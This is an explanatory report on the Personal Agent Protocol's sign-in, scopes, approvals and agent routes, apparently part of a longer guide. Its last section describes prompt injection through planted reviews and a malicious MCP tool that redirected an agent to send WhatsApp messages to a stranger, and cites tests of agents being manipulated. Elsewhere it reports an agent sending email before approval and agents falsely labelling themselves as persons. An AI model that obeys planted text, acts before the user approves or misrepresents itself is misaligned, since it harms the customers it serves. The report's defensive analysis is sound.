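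Extra security checks are also a problem. If the shop texts the customer a code, the customer has to give it to the agent, even though banks and shops have spent years telling people never to share these codes. A passkey won't work at all, because the browser uses it only on the website it belongs to.

Draft 0.1 has two safeguards that companies control. They don't have to offer mediated sign-in, and if they do, they can allow it fewer scopes than direct sign-in. Datalayer's toolkit adds several more:

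- The user enters credentials in a protected display that sends them to the company without passing them through the AI model. A malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing a password it never received.
- The company's software limits the number of attempts. Without a limit, criminals could use agents to try long lists of stolen passwords.
- If the company's server redirects a request to another address, the toolkit doesn't send the contents again, since they might include a password.
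- Automated tests check that credentials don't turn up in logs, error messages, web addresses or text given to the model.

Datalayer's *Example flows* also explains where the data goes at each stage of a visit and what may safely reach the model. But these protections are part of one toolkit. A company that accepts a password from another agent can't tell whether that agent showed the password to a model or saved a copy.

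Password managers offer another approach. In its 22 October announcement of 1Password for Agents, 1Password (2026) warns that people who hand over a password may lose control of a saved copy. With its product, the agent requests a login when it reaches the sign-in page. If the user approves, the agent can sign in without seeing or storing the password. 1Password is working with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and users can join a waiting list on its product page. The product would protect the password on websites that don't use Poppy, but once the agent is signed in to an ordinary website, it can usually still do whatever the customer can.

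Direct sign-in is the better choice for an account with saved cards and years of orders. Device sign-in is a reasonable substitute when the agent can't open a page for the user. Mediated sign-in is easier to justify for a booking reference than for a password that gives access to the whole account.

### Renewing, narrowing and revoking access

After sign-in, Atlas holds an account token. It lasts much longer than a session token, so the customer doesn't have to sign in again next week to check whether the refund has arrived.

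In Datalayer's toolkit, Atlas gets a new account token every time it renews its access, and the old one stops working. OAuth services often use this rotation to detect theft. If a thief copies the account token, whichever of them renews second will send the sign-in server an old token. That suggests two parties have copies, and the server can cancel them all. The thief would also need Atlas's private key, since draft 0.1 requires DPoP everywhere except at MCP servers.

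Rotation can occasionally lock out a legitimate agent. If the connection drops after the server issues a new token but before Atlas receives it, Atlas has only the old one. The customer may then have to sign in again, unless the server still accepts the old token for a short grace period.

An agent can also narrow its access. Suppose the customer let Atlas see and change orders to arrange the return. Once Manzanita has accepted the jacket, Atlas only has to track the refund, so it can exchange its account token for one that doesn't allow changes. Under OAuth's general rules, when an app renews a token, it can ask for less access than the user approved, but not more. If Atlas later needs to change another order, the customer has to approve that again.

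Either the customer or the company can end the access completely. When the customer disconnects the shop, Atlas can send its account token to a separate revocation address on Manzanita's sign-in server. Manzanita can also revoke the token on its own initiative, for example if Atlas starts behaving strangely.

Revocation may not take effect everywhere at once. If Manzanita's servers check only a session token's signature and expiry time, they will keep accepting a token they issued before the revocation until it expires. With ten-minute tokens, Atlas could continue for up to ten minutes. A company can prevent this by also checking tokens against a list of revoked ones, but each check requires an extra lookup. It might check the list for refunds and changes of address but not for product searches.

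After a mediated sign-in, revoking the token may not end the agent's access. If the agent kept the password, it could sign in again and get a new token, so the customer would also have to change the password.

### What version 1.0 changed

Version 1.0 still has sessions and still lets an agent sign in for its user. Park lists four changes from the earlier drafts. None removes a sign-in method, but one refines how the protocol uses existing standards, which could include details of sign-in.

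The move to a single list of scopes could affect mediated sign-in. In draft 0.1, a company could give one sign-in method fewer scopes than another. The version 1.0 example doesn't show whether this is still possible, so a company that relied on this safeguard should check the new specification before upgrading.

The example also has a scope called `poppy:browser-sign-in`, which lets the agent use the company's website while signed in. In draft 0.1, the agent's browser could join a session that the user had already signed in to, and the company applied the user's permissions on each page. With the new scope, a user can let Atlas see orders through an API without also letting it browse the website while signed in.

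## Setting what the agent may see, change and buy

Under Poppy, the company decides what a personal agent can do once it has signed in to a customer's account, and the customer chooses which of those things to allow. Some actions, such as buying a ticket, may also need the customer's approval each time.

### From blocked to full access

The table below compares the hotel example from the Personal Agent Protocol website with Park's airline example from *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*.

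| Level of access | At a hotel | At an airline |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any agent | Search for rooms | Search for flights |
| After the customer signs in | See the customer's reservations | See the customer's itinerary |
| With the customer's approval | Book a room | Buy a ticket |
| Full access | Anything the customer can do | Anything the customer can do |

A company can choose different levels for different tasks. Later levels aren't always riskier. Someone might mind an agent reading years of pharmacy orders more than they mind it booking a hotel room with free cancellation.

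Companies could already build these levels without Poppy. Carbone, in *securing chatgpt apps*, describes MyHotels, a demonstration booking app for ChatGPT. It starts with public access, then requires the user to sign in for private data, and finally asks them to approve a transaction. The approval step uses CIBA, a sign-in standard that lets a company contact the customer directly, usually on their phone, so the app doesn't have to relay the answer. But MyHotels runs on one vendor's platform and serves one assistant, while Poppy gives companies a common way to offer such levels to any personal agent.

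### When the company and the customer set different limits

The company decides which scopes to offer. The agent then requests the ones it needs, and the customer decides which to grant. An agent can use a scope only if it passes all three stages:

*usable scopes = offered by the company ∩ requested by the agent ∩ granted by the customer*

The symbol ∩ means that a scope has to be in every group, so the stricter limit always applies. Even if an airline lets agents change seats, an agent can't do so for a passenger who has only let it see the itinerary. If a passenger wants an agent to cancel a flight but the airline doesn't offer that scope, the passenger can't grant it and has to cancel some other way.

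The company's ordinary rules still apply. An agent with permission to return items has to do so within the shop's usual returns period, such as 30 days. Mercury, which provides business and personal banking, lets customers' agents request transfers, but says it sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policies. If a business requires a second employee to approve large payments, that employee must also approve any large payment an agent requests.

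The agent's maker can add further limits. According to Gear Live (2026), Meta's Muse has one-time payment cards, an audit log and a gatekeeper isolated from the rest of the system. Gear Live considers this a careful design, but points out that Meta paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over privacy violations. These protections are not part of Poppy, so users have to trust Meta to maintain them.

### From read and write to a company's own scopes

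Manzanita's file in draft 0.1 offers two scopes, `poppy:read` and `poppy:write`. On 11 October, the independent tracker poppy.md described read-only and write access as the only options and listed finer permissions among the features still to come.

Two scopes are easy to understand, but the second, write access, can cover many actions. A customer who wants Atlas to exchange a jacket at Manzanita has to grant write access. If Manzanita also lets agents cancel orders and edit saved addresses, the same permission covers those too.

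Developers may have had more freedom than it appears from the tracker. On 12 October, Charles published sample code for a shop with scopes called `orders:read` and `orders:write`, using a toolkit that follows draft 0.1. But these scopes still divide access into reading and writing.

The example file for version 1.0 goes further. It has three scopes for particular parts of the account and one for using the website:

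| Scope | Description for the customer, in brief | Hints for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `orders:read` | See orders, returns and bookings. Needed to track an order or find one to change. | No changes; personal data |
| `orders:write` | Swap or send back items and alter bookings. The agent must have this to change an order in any way. | Irreversible changes; personal data |
| `addresses` | See and change saved delivery addresses. Not needed to enter an address at checkout. | None |
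| `poppy:browser-sign-in` | Use the website while signed in, with the other access the customer approves. | None |

The first three descriptions also explain when an agent needs the scope. If an agent requests `addresses` just to place an order, the customer can see that the request is unnecessary and refuse it.

The company decides how finely to divide its permissions. In this example, a customer can't let the agent look up a saved address without also letting it change that address. A customer who grants `orders:write` for one jacket also lets the agent return other items. Example Company could offer more scopes, but customers would then have a longer list to read.

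### Three requests and the permissions they need

Suppose a customer of Example Company is waiting for some boots, wants a warmer jacket and is about to move house. The customer's agent makes three requests through the company's API:

1. Find out when the boots will arrive.
2. Find the jacket order and exchange the jacket for a warmer one.
3. Replace the saved delivery address with the new one.

The result depends on what the customer has granted:

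| Scopes granted | Track the boots | Exchange the jacket | Change the saved address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| `orders:read` | Yes | No | No |
| `orders:read` and `orders:write` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `orders:read` and `addresses` | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exchange needs two scopes because the agent has to find the order before it can change it. If the customer grants only `orders:write` but supplies the order number, the exchange might still work, depending on how the company built its API.

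When the server rejects a request, the agent can tell the customer which permission is missing and ask whether to grant it. It shouldn't try to get the same result another way, such as by signing in to the ordinary website with a saved password.

If a customer withholds the `addresses` scope, the agent can't edit the saved addresses, but it doesn't need this scope to type a different address at checkout. The customer has to check the address on each new order to make sure it goes to the right place.

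None of the four scopes specifically covers buying. A company could create a scope for placing orders, but that scope alone wouldn't set a price limit or provide a way to pay.

### Using hints to decide when to ask

With the hints in the version 1.0 example, an agent with permission to see orders could check a delivery date without asking the user again, but stop to ask before exchanging a jacket. The personal-data hint could signal that the agent shouldn't mention the order to another company.

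Each hint applies to a whole scope, so it can't distinguish between the actions within it. Moving a restaurant booking by half an hour and returning the last jacket in a customer's size both come under "irreversible". An agent that follows the hint strictly will ask the user about both.

An agent should treat a scope without hints as one that might make permanent changes, until it knows more. The example has no hints for `addresses`, although a parcel could go to a stranger if the address is wrong.

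### Approving one exact action

A scope covers a type of action and lasts until someone revokes it. Before an agent spends $400, the user will probably want to see the price and terms of that particular purchase. The user's approval should then apply only to what they saw.

*n8n Agent Approval Payload Hash* (Chaudary, 2026) shows how an approval can be applied to content that changed after the reviewer approved it. Chaudary tested an AI agent in n8n, a tool for automating tasks, with a program standing in for a publishing service. A reviewer approved a post containing the words "5 tries". The agent then retried the step and produced a new version with "10 tries", which went out under the earlier approval.

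Chaudary's remedy was to have the software hash the approved text, hash the text again before publishing, and stop if the two hashes differ. In a scripted test, it refused to publish the rewritten post. This was one developer's experiment and didn't involve Poppy, but a hotel price or a delivery address could also change after approval.

The Operations extension in Datalayer's toolkit deals with this problem by numbering each version of a proposed action. An exchange at Manzanita might go like this (the prices are invented):

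1. Atlas asks Manzanita to exchange the jacket.
2. Manzanita proposes revision 1, which offers a warmer jacket for an extra $30 with delivery to the customer's home.
3. Before the customer answers, that jacket sells out. Manzanita proposes revision 2, with a different jacket for an extra $45.
4. Atlas shows revision 2 to the customer, who approves it.
5. Atlas confirms revision 2, and Manzanita carries out the exchange.

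If the customer had approved revision 1 just before the jacket sold out, Manzanita would still need a new approval for revision 2.

Manzanita also performs an approved operation at most once. If the connection drops after step 5, Atlas may have no record of whether the exchange went through. It can safely send the confirmation again, because Manzanita won't charge the customer twice. The rule doesn't guarantee that the exchange happens, so Atlas should check the result before reporting success.

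For routine tasks, a user can approve a standing permission with a limit on each of its terms. For example, a business might let an agent pay one supplier up to $500 per invoice until the end of the year. A $480 invoice from that supplier would qualify, but a $600 invoice or one from another supplier would need separate approval. To limit its total spending, the business has to include that as a term, since ten $480 invoices would otherwise all qualify.

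Even with exact approval, if Atlas describes revision 2 as a free exchange, the customer may approve it without knowing about the $45. Atlas should therefore show the price, item and address as Manzanita supplied them, not just a summary written by its AI model.

### Is the Operations extension part of Poppy?

Operations is an extension, not part of the core of draft 0.1. Charles lists "PAP draft 0.1" and "the Operations extension v1" separately among the things the toolkit supports.

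It is less clear who wrote the extension. Charles doesn't name an author or describe it as Datalayer's own invention. Datalayer includes it among examples that it says cover implemented features of the protocol, which makes the extension look more official. But the protocol lets companies and industries write their own extensions, so an extension can work with Poppy without coming from Sierra or Meta.

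It is safest to describe this as an optional extension that Datalayer supports. A company that wants to use it should ask each agent's maker whether the agent supports it too, because an agent that follows version 1.0 of Poppy may not.

### Signed approvals and payments were still planned

According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the protocol's roadmap on 18 November. Sierra's list of posts by Bret Taylor, which runs to 23 November, shows no release after version 1.0, so companies can't yet rely on the protocol itself for either feature.

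Without a signed approval, a company may have only the agent's word that the customer agreed. If a customer disputes a $400 hotel booking, for example, Atlas's signature on the request doesn't show that the customer approved the price.

One solution would be for the customer's phone to sign the exact proposal with a key that the agent can't use. The hotel could check the signature before booking the room and keep it as evidence. It would prove that the customer's phone signed those terms, though not that the customer had read them.

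A payment tied to an approval could similarly go through only for the approved amount and company, so an agent couldn't use a $45 approval to spend $90. One-time cards like Muse's make a stolen card number less useful, but an agent can still use one to buy the wrong jacket.

Until these features are ready, companies have to use their own approval steps. Turkish Airlines lets an agent look for a business-class upgrade for a loyalty scheme member, who approves it before payment. The airline is still working on a way to complete the purchase without leaving the conversation.

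Companies can also ask for approval on their own websites. Datalayer's sample company has web pages for operations, which could be used for this. The customer might have to sign in again, but the company would receive the answer directly. CIBA, which MyHotels uses, is another way to do this.

### Do people read permission screens?

All these controls work better if customers read what they approve, but research on older permission screens suggests that most don't. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

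That study is old, and Android users at the time had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or not install it, so they had little reason to read the list closely. Poppy customers can refuse a scope, which may lead them to read the request more carefully. But they see the request while they are trying to get something done, such as a refund, so they may also approve it quickly.

Cookie notices are a closer comparison because they often offer a choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different notices on a German website. More visitors accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that steered visitors towards accepting also had a large effect. Customers might therefore grant less under version 1.0's separate scopes than under a single write permission, but probably not if every box is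 already ticked.

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept the recommended settings, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard". This is a consultant's opinion, offered without data, but the cookie study's findings are consistent with it. Neely also argues that whoever sets the defaults will be in a strong position to charge businesses for access.

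Under Poppy, both the agent's maker and the company influence the defaults. The maker decides which scopes the agent requests, and may be tempted to request them all at the start to avoid interrupting the user later. The company writes the scope descriptions and, with direct sign-in, designs the page where the customer chooses. A retailer that wants people to keep visiting its website could make an ordinary permission sound alarming.

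An agent should by default request only the permissions its current task needs. Atlas can ask to see orders when the customer wants a delivery date, and ask for permission to change them only when the customer wants to exchange something. It should ask the customer to approve individual actions only when they cost money or are hard to undo. If it also asks before every product search, the customer may get used to tapping "approve" and do the same for a $400 booking.

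## Carrying out the task through APIs, web pages or the company's agent

Once an agent has the permissions it needs, it can start on the task. In draft 0.1, a company can let it work through an API, the company's web pages, or a conversation with the company's agent. Version 1.0 keeps all three routes. The company chooses which to offer, and the agent can switch between them within one session.

| | API | Web pages | Company agent |
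|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Routine tasks, such as tracking a parcel | Tasks that the company has built only for people | Questions of policy and unusual cases |
| Cost to the company | High if it has to build the API, low for each use afterwards | Low at first, but every page has to enforce the agent's permissions | An AI model for every conversation, plus links to orders and accounts |
| Speed for the user | Usually seconds | Often the slowest route for a routine task | Several messages, and longer if an employee has to help |
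| Usual failure | The API has no function for the task | The agent misreads a page or clicks the wrong thing | The two agents misunderstand each other |

A company that offers only its website spends little, but the agent's maker then has to pay for an AI model to interpret every page.

### Calling an API

Suppose a customer wants to know when some boots will arrive, and the shop describes its API with OpenAPI. The agent works like this:

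1. It uses poppy.json to find the API's description, which lists the requests the API accepts, the details each one needs and the form of the answer.
2. It chooses the request for looking up an order and fills in the order number.
3. It sends the request with its session token and a fresh DPoP proof.
4. The shop's server checks that the customer has granted access to orders, then returns the delivery date as a labelled value.

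With MCP, the agent connects to the company's MCP server, requests a list of tools and calls the one it needs. The user is unlikely to notice any difference.

Poppy standardises how an agent reaches an API, but each API keeps its own schema (its field names and formats). One shop might label the delivery date `delivery_date` and another `eta`. AI models can usually handle such differences, so an agent can use an API that the agent's developers have never seen. Models can still get details wrong, such as shoe sizes that differ between countries.

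According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, review recent transactions, categorise spending and organise receipts. These tasks suit an API because the data already has a regular form. Agents can also shop through APIs. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes commands for searching its catalogue, filling a basket, creating a checkout and tracking an order. These commands use MCP servers that follow the Universal Commerce Protocol, a separate standard for shopping. Another command hands the buyer over, so a person can still take part in the purchase.

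An API fails when the task doesn't fit its functions. For example, a returns API might accept only "wrong size", "faulty" and "unwanted" as reasons, but the customer is returning a jacket because they wore it for a week and found it too cold. If their agent picks "faulty" to get the request through, it makes a false claim in the customer's name. The agent should instead explain the reason to the company's agent, if there is one.

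### Using the company's web pages

On a website, the agent's software takes a screenshot or reads the page's code. An AI model chooses what to click or type, and the browser does it. These steps then repeat, and even a short returns form can take many rounds.

Zhao (2025), in *Browser for Agent to Access Web Context*, a set of slides from Microsoft's Edge browser team, describes this method as slow, expensive and unpredictable. One problem is that a page's layout and code don't reliably indicate what its parts mean. Zhao recommends keeping the method as a fallback.

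Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) gives some figures. Shopify compared ordinary browser automation with WebMCP, which lets a web page offer agents a list of functions to call, so they don't have to find the right buttons. In a checkout test with 60 attempts for each method:

- WebMCP took 10.3 seconds per attempt, and browser automation took 27.4.
- WebMCP cost 58% less.
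- WebMCP succeeded all 60 times, and browser automation succeeded 56 times.

The difference in reliability could be luck. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures would come from the same method about one time in eight. The differences in speed and cost are large, but they come from one company's checkout, and Shopify had already installed WebMCP on its shops. The test also didn't involve Poppy, but it is still useful here because an API, like WebMCP, spares an agent the work of interpreting pages.

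Shopify nevertheless wants agents to keep using shops' websites, with the buyer watching or stepping in when necessary. It argues that this lets merchants keep their own branding and their relationship with the customer. A company may therefore prefer that agents use its website even when an API would be faster.

Agent makers also have reason to support more than one method. PPC Land reports that independent inspectors of Muse's code found three separate ways for Muse to complete a purchase.

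Failures on a website usually have ordinary causes, such as a pop-up covering a button, a redesign moving a menu, or the agent selecting the wrong size. The agent may also wrongly treat a page thanking the customer for their request as proof that the shop has accepted the return. It should look for a return number or check the order again before it reports success.

### Keeping the browser in the same session

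An agent that has already signed in through Poppy shouldn't have to start again when it opens the company's website. In draft 0.1, its browser joins the existing session as follows:

1. The browser proves to the company which session it belongs to.
2. The company sets its own cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request.
3. The company uses the cookie to recognise the user and find the permissions that go with the sign-in.
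4. It applies those permissions on every page.

API calls and conversations use the session token instead, but all three routes belong to the same visit. If the user's agent asks the company's agent about a return and then opens the returns page, the company can connect the two. The Personal Agent Protocol website describes this as a benefit for companies, which can follow a customer's activity across channels. To do so, a company has to link its website, API and conversation records, which may be in separate systems.

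Cookies are convenient because browsers send them automatically, whereas an ordinary browser has no built-in way to sign a fresh DPoP proof for every page and image. But someone who copies a cookie may be able to use it from another browser unless the company adds further protection. A short expiry time limits how long a stolen cookie can be used.

The harder job for the company is applying permissions on every page. If a customer has given an agent read-only access, the server has to refuse any request from the agent to cancel an order. Hiding the "Cancel order" button isn't enough, because the agent's software could send the same request without it. A large shop may have hundreds of old forms, and it needs to check each one that can change something. Under version 1.0, a shop that hasn't finished this work could leave out the scope for browsing while signed in and offer agents its API first.

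### Talking to the company agent

A conversation suits tasks that need some explanation or judgement, such as returning a jacket that has no fault but isn't warm enough. The personal agent sends a message to the address in poppy.json. The company agent may answer, ask for more details or request a sign-in. The personal agent replies with what it already knows and consults its user about the rest. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) notes that this route partly overlaps with Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents.

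Both sides pay to run an AI model throughout the conversation. A company that already has an AI customer service agent, as Sierra's clients do, has less to build, but it still has to connect that agent to Poppy and make sure it stays within each visitor's permissions.

#### Text and structured data

In draft 0.1, messages can combine ordinary text with structured data. Manzanita's company agent might write, "You can return the jacket for a refund of $180 if you post it by Friday." The same message could contain the order number, the amount, the currency and the exact date as labelled values.

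The text explains the offer, and the data gives Atlas's software values it can use without needing an AI model to extract them from the text. For example, the software can compare the refund with the price on the order or put the deadline in the customer's calendar. If the amount is $180 in the text but $150 in the data, Atlas should ask Manzanita which is right before the customer accepts.

Structured data doesn't by itself make the offer binding. A company agent could promise a refund without recording it in the shop's order system, so Atlas should ask for a return number at the end, just as it would on the website.

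#### Labels for people and AI

Both sides state whether a person or an AI is speaking. Usually, Atlas speaks to Manzanita for the customer. Draft 0.1 also lets the customer talk to the company directly through the personal agent. Datalayer's toolkit supports this feature and calls it Direct Conversations. A customer might prefer to speak directly for a complaint, or for a medical question that they don't want an AI to paraphrase.

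A label showing whether an AI or a person is speaking lets the company adapt its replies. An AI can take the full returns policy in one message, while a person may want a short answer and a question about what happened. The label also matters when the company needs consent, because "Yes, go ahead" from an AI may mean that the customer has agreed, or only that the AI thinks the customer would.

Each side supplies its own label, so a dishonest agent could label itself "person". A company shouldn't approve a large refund just because the request has that label.

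#### Messages that arrive twice

Replies to ordinary messages can be lost, just like replies to approved operations. If Atlas asks Manzanita to start a return, receives no reply and asks again, Manzanita could create two returns.

Datalayer's toolkit, which Charles describes, handles this by making messages idempotent, meaning that sending one twice has the same effect as sending it once. The usual method is to give each message an identifier. If Manzanita receives the same identifier again, it returns its earlier answer without repeating the action.

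This works only if Atlas's software resends the original message. If it has the AI model write the request again, the new version may get a new identifier, and Manzanita will then treat it as a second request. Chaudary's n8n agent made a related mistake when it rewrote a post during a retry.

The toolkit also keeps events in order, so Atlas doesn't process "return cancelled" before "return accepted". Atlas can check for new events at intervals or keep a connection open and receive them as they happen.

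### Handing the conversation to a person

Some problems need an employee. In an example on the Personal Agent Protocol website, a customer's internet connection keeps dropping. The provider's website might be enough to check for a local outage or restart the router. If the fault continues, an employee can look at the line's history and decide whether to send an engineer.

In a good handover, the employee receives the earlier messages and test results, so the customer doesn't have to restart the router again. The label on the company's side changes from AI to person. The customer can also take over from the personal agent, for example to describe the lights on the router.

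An employee might not reply until the next morning. Push notifications, which would let a company alert the agent, were still on the protocol's roadmap on 18 November, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*. Until they are added, the agent has to keep checking for a reply. If it checks too rarely, the customer could miss an appointment offer.

### The jacket return from request to refund

In the jacket example on the Personal Agent Protocol website, Atlas tells the customer it will ask Manzanita about a return and something warmer. It then finds the company's agent, asks about the return, and has the customer sign in when Manzanita needs to see the order.

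The table follows that outline under the rules of draft 0.1. The refund details are invented, and the customer decides against a replacement.

| Stage | What the customer sees | What Atlas sees | What Manzanita sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Atlas's promise to ask the shop | The request, and the address of the company agent in poppy.json | Someone fetching a public file |
| Guest question | A short summary of the returns policy | The policy, and any warmer jackets in stock | A question from Atlas for a user who hasn't signed in |
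| Sign-in | Manzanita's sign-in page, with a choice of read and write access | Tokens for the access granted, but no password | The customer's account and the chosen permissions |
| Offer | A $180 refund if the jacket is in the post by Friday | The same terms as text and structured data | The order and the conversation so far |
| Confirmation | A return number and a postage label | The return number and the deadline | A new return on the order, with a record that Atlas requested it |
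| Refund | A message that the money has arrived | The completed refund, after checking again | The jacket in the warehouse and a closed return |

The customer must grant both read and write access at sign-in. With read access alone, Manzanita's company agent can find the order but must refuse to start the return.

The conversation may end that evening, but the refund will take longer. If the company has received the jacket but still hasn't issued the refund, Atlas can open a new session and use the return number to ask why.

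Developers can run a similar example from Datalayer, in which a customer called Ada has her agent exchange a jacket at Manzanita. It covers the task from the first question to an exchange that Ada has approved.

### Changing route when a flight is delayed

In the flight-delay example on the same website, an agent could divide the work between the airline's three routes like this:

1. It uses an API to confirm the delay and find seats on other flights. Turkish Airlines already lets agents look up fares, flight status and stopovers.
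2. It asks the company agent whether the airline will pay for a hotel, since the answer may depend on the cause of the delay and the passenger's circumstances.
3. It opens the website to complete a step that the airline hasn't made available elsewhere, such as choosing a seat from a map.

The session carries the passenger's identity and permissions from one route to the next, but the airline's systems may not all update at once. For example, a booking made through the API might take a minute to appear on the website.

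Switching between the API, web pages and the company's agent is riskiest just after a failure. Suppose the personal agent requests a new flight through the API, gets no reply, and then asks the company's agent to make the same booking. The identifier that prevents repeated messages may not work across both channels, so the passenger could end up with two seats. The personal agent should check whether the original request succeeded before it switches.

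### Extensions and the commerce extension

Features that only some industries need belong in extensions, not in the core protocol. A bank or an internet provider, for example, doesn't need a standard way to describe jacket sizes. In draft 0.1, companies and industries can extend discovery, identity, APIs and conversations. The website lists payments, push notifications and interactive elements as possible additions.

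The commerce extension that Shopify helped write for version 1.0 gives shops shared rules for things they have in common, such as stock levels, baskets, delivery options and returns, so an agent has less to work out at each new shop. A company that doesn't sell goods can leave the extension out and still use Poppy for sign-in, permissions and conversations.

Version 1.0 doesn't include payments tied to an approval, so a shop still needs an existing checkout or another payment system to finish a sale.

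Shopify's involvement should help the extension fit the millions of products sold through its shops. But a supermarket that sells meat by weight, or a furniture shop that makes sofas to order, may need features that Shopify's merchants rarely use. Either could add its own extension, but agents would need extra software to use it. If many companies did this, agent makers would again have to write separate code for each company.

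### Guidance for agents and feedback for companies

Version 1.0 expanded the features for guiding agents and collecting their feedback. Its example file includes a simple form of guidance: scope descriptions that explain when an agent needs a permission. A company could similarly tell agents which route to use, such as the API for deliveries and the company agent for damaged goods.

Feedback from agents could help a company find faults that its own records don't explain. If an agent leaves a returns page halfway through, the shop may see only an abandoned form. The agent might be able to report that the form rejected a valid order number, or that it allowed only 14 days for a return when the written policy allowed 30.

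Datalayer's toolkit for draft 0.1 records an event at each stage of a visit, including discovery, sign-in and conversation, and removes sensitive details. A company could see from these records that most visits fail at sign-in, for example, then use agents' feedback to find out why. It should still check that feedback, since an agent's maker might describe an inconvenient approval step as a fault.

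## Guarding against mistakes and manipulation after sign-in

A personal agent can identify itself correctly, sign in on the right page and stay within its scopes, but still return the wrong jacket. Poppy's checks show which agent is asking and whether the customer has allowed that type of action, but not whether the customer wanted this particular action or whether someone else influenced the agent's choice.

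### Mistakes within the agent's permission

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes connecting Instinct's agent to Gmail and using it to draft a reply to a company's press representative. The agent sent the email before Bhatia had approved the final wording. No harm came of it, and Bhatia has since told the agent always to ask first.

Gmail didn't block the message because the agent had permission to send email. The same could happen under Poppy. If a customer lets Atlas change orders at Manzanita and Atlas exchanges the wrong jacket, Manzanita's server still receives a valid request. Manzanita could prevent this by asking the customer to approve the details of each exchange. An instruction like Bhatia's is weaker protection unless the agent's software enforces it, because otherwise the same AI model that sent the email too early has to follow it.

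Agents also get simple comparisons wrong. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock shop that shows eight products at a time. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. In another test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7% of attempts. Errors became rarer as the differences grew.

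The order in which a user lists preferences can affect what an agent buys. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol shopping tasks with two preferences, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Of the products it had looked at, the model usually bought the one that was best on the first preference. It did so in 45 of 50 attempts with the preferences in one order and in 41 of 50 with the order reversed. A user who cares more about battery life should therefore say so.

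Poppy can reduce some misreadings, since an API returns a price as a labelled value and the agent doesn't have to find it on a page. But the company never sees the conversation between the agent and its user, so it can't check whether the agent understood the request.

### Text that gives the agent instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an AI agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page together as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from information on the page.

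Manic (2026), in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack*, warns that the text can also sit in user comments on an honest company's own site. Suppose a stranger posts a review at Manzanita that contains instructions for AI agents. Atlas's checks all succeed because the domain is genuine, the sign-in server belongs to it, and the review comes from Manzanita's own server. Using the API may not help if one of the fields it returns contains the reviews.

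Tools can carry such text too. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to two MCP servers. One gave access to the user's WhatsApp messages. The other appeared to offer random facts, but later changed its tool's description so that the agent would send the user's messages to a stranger. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so a request for approval offered little protection. A personal agent that works with many companies in one day could face the same problem if text from one company affects how it uses its access at another.

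Indirect prompt injection attempts are becoming more common. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point detected about five times as many in May 2026 as in March, and they approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. Many of these attempts may have failed.

Whether manipulation succeeds depends heavily on the model. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where AI agents representing customers looked for restaurants or building contractors and other AI agents answered for the businesses. The researchers then put manipulative text into some of the business descriptions: fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection.

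- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** resisted almost all of it.
- **GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash** mostly resisted, but in the restaurant market the stronger injection won the manipulative business an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini.
- **GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B** often sent every payment to the manipulative business after an injection.

These models are now old, and the attacks were fairly crude. Later tests are broader. The LivePI benchmark from Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) places hostile text in seven kinds of input, including emails, downloaded files, web pages and group chats. The attacks have five malicious goals, including stealing protected information and changing security settings.

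The Personal Agent Protocol website lists no filter for planted text among the features of draft 0.1. The agent's maker has to filter such text, and the company also has to filter comments on its own pages. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that developers still have work to do against prompt injection. It recommends that organisations deploying agents use established controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as isolating the agent from other systems and giving it the least access it needs.

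Poppy's scopes are a control of this kind. If a planted review contains instructions to cancel an order and Atlas tries to follow them, Manzanita's server refuses the request if the customer has granted only read access. Datalayer's toolkit adds another control by keeping passwords away from the model.

### Why narrow permissions don't make a failure less likely

Suppose one page in a hundred misleads an agent, and that each page is independent of the others. The chance that the agent gets through one page safely is 0.99. For 200 pages:

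*chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 0.87*

An agent that reads 200 pages therefore has about an 87% chance of going wrong at least once. The customer's permissions don't appear in the formula. They affect what happens next, as the scopes from the version 1.0 example file illustrate:

| Scopes granted | What a misled agent might do at that company | Chance of at least one failure in 200 pages |
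|---|---|---|
| None | Recommend the wrong product | 87% |
| `orders:read` | Also reveal what the customer has bought | 87% |
| `orders:read` and `orders:write` | Also return or exchange the wrong items | 87% |
| All three, with `addresses` | Also change where future parcels go | 87% |

To lower the chance of being misled, the agent has to read fewer pages or resist more of them. The chance falls to about 18% if the agent reads 20 pages instead of 200, or if it still reads 200 but only one in a thousand misleads it. Using an API can therefore lower the chance, which a narrower scope can't do, provided that the agent reads less text written by strangers.

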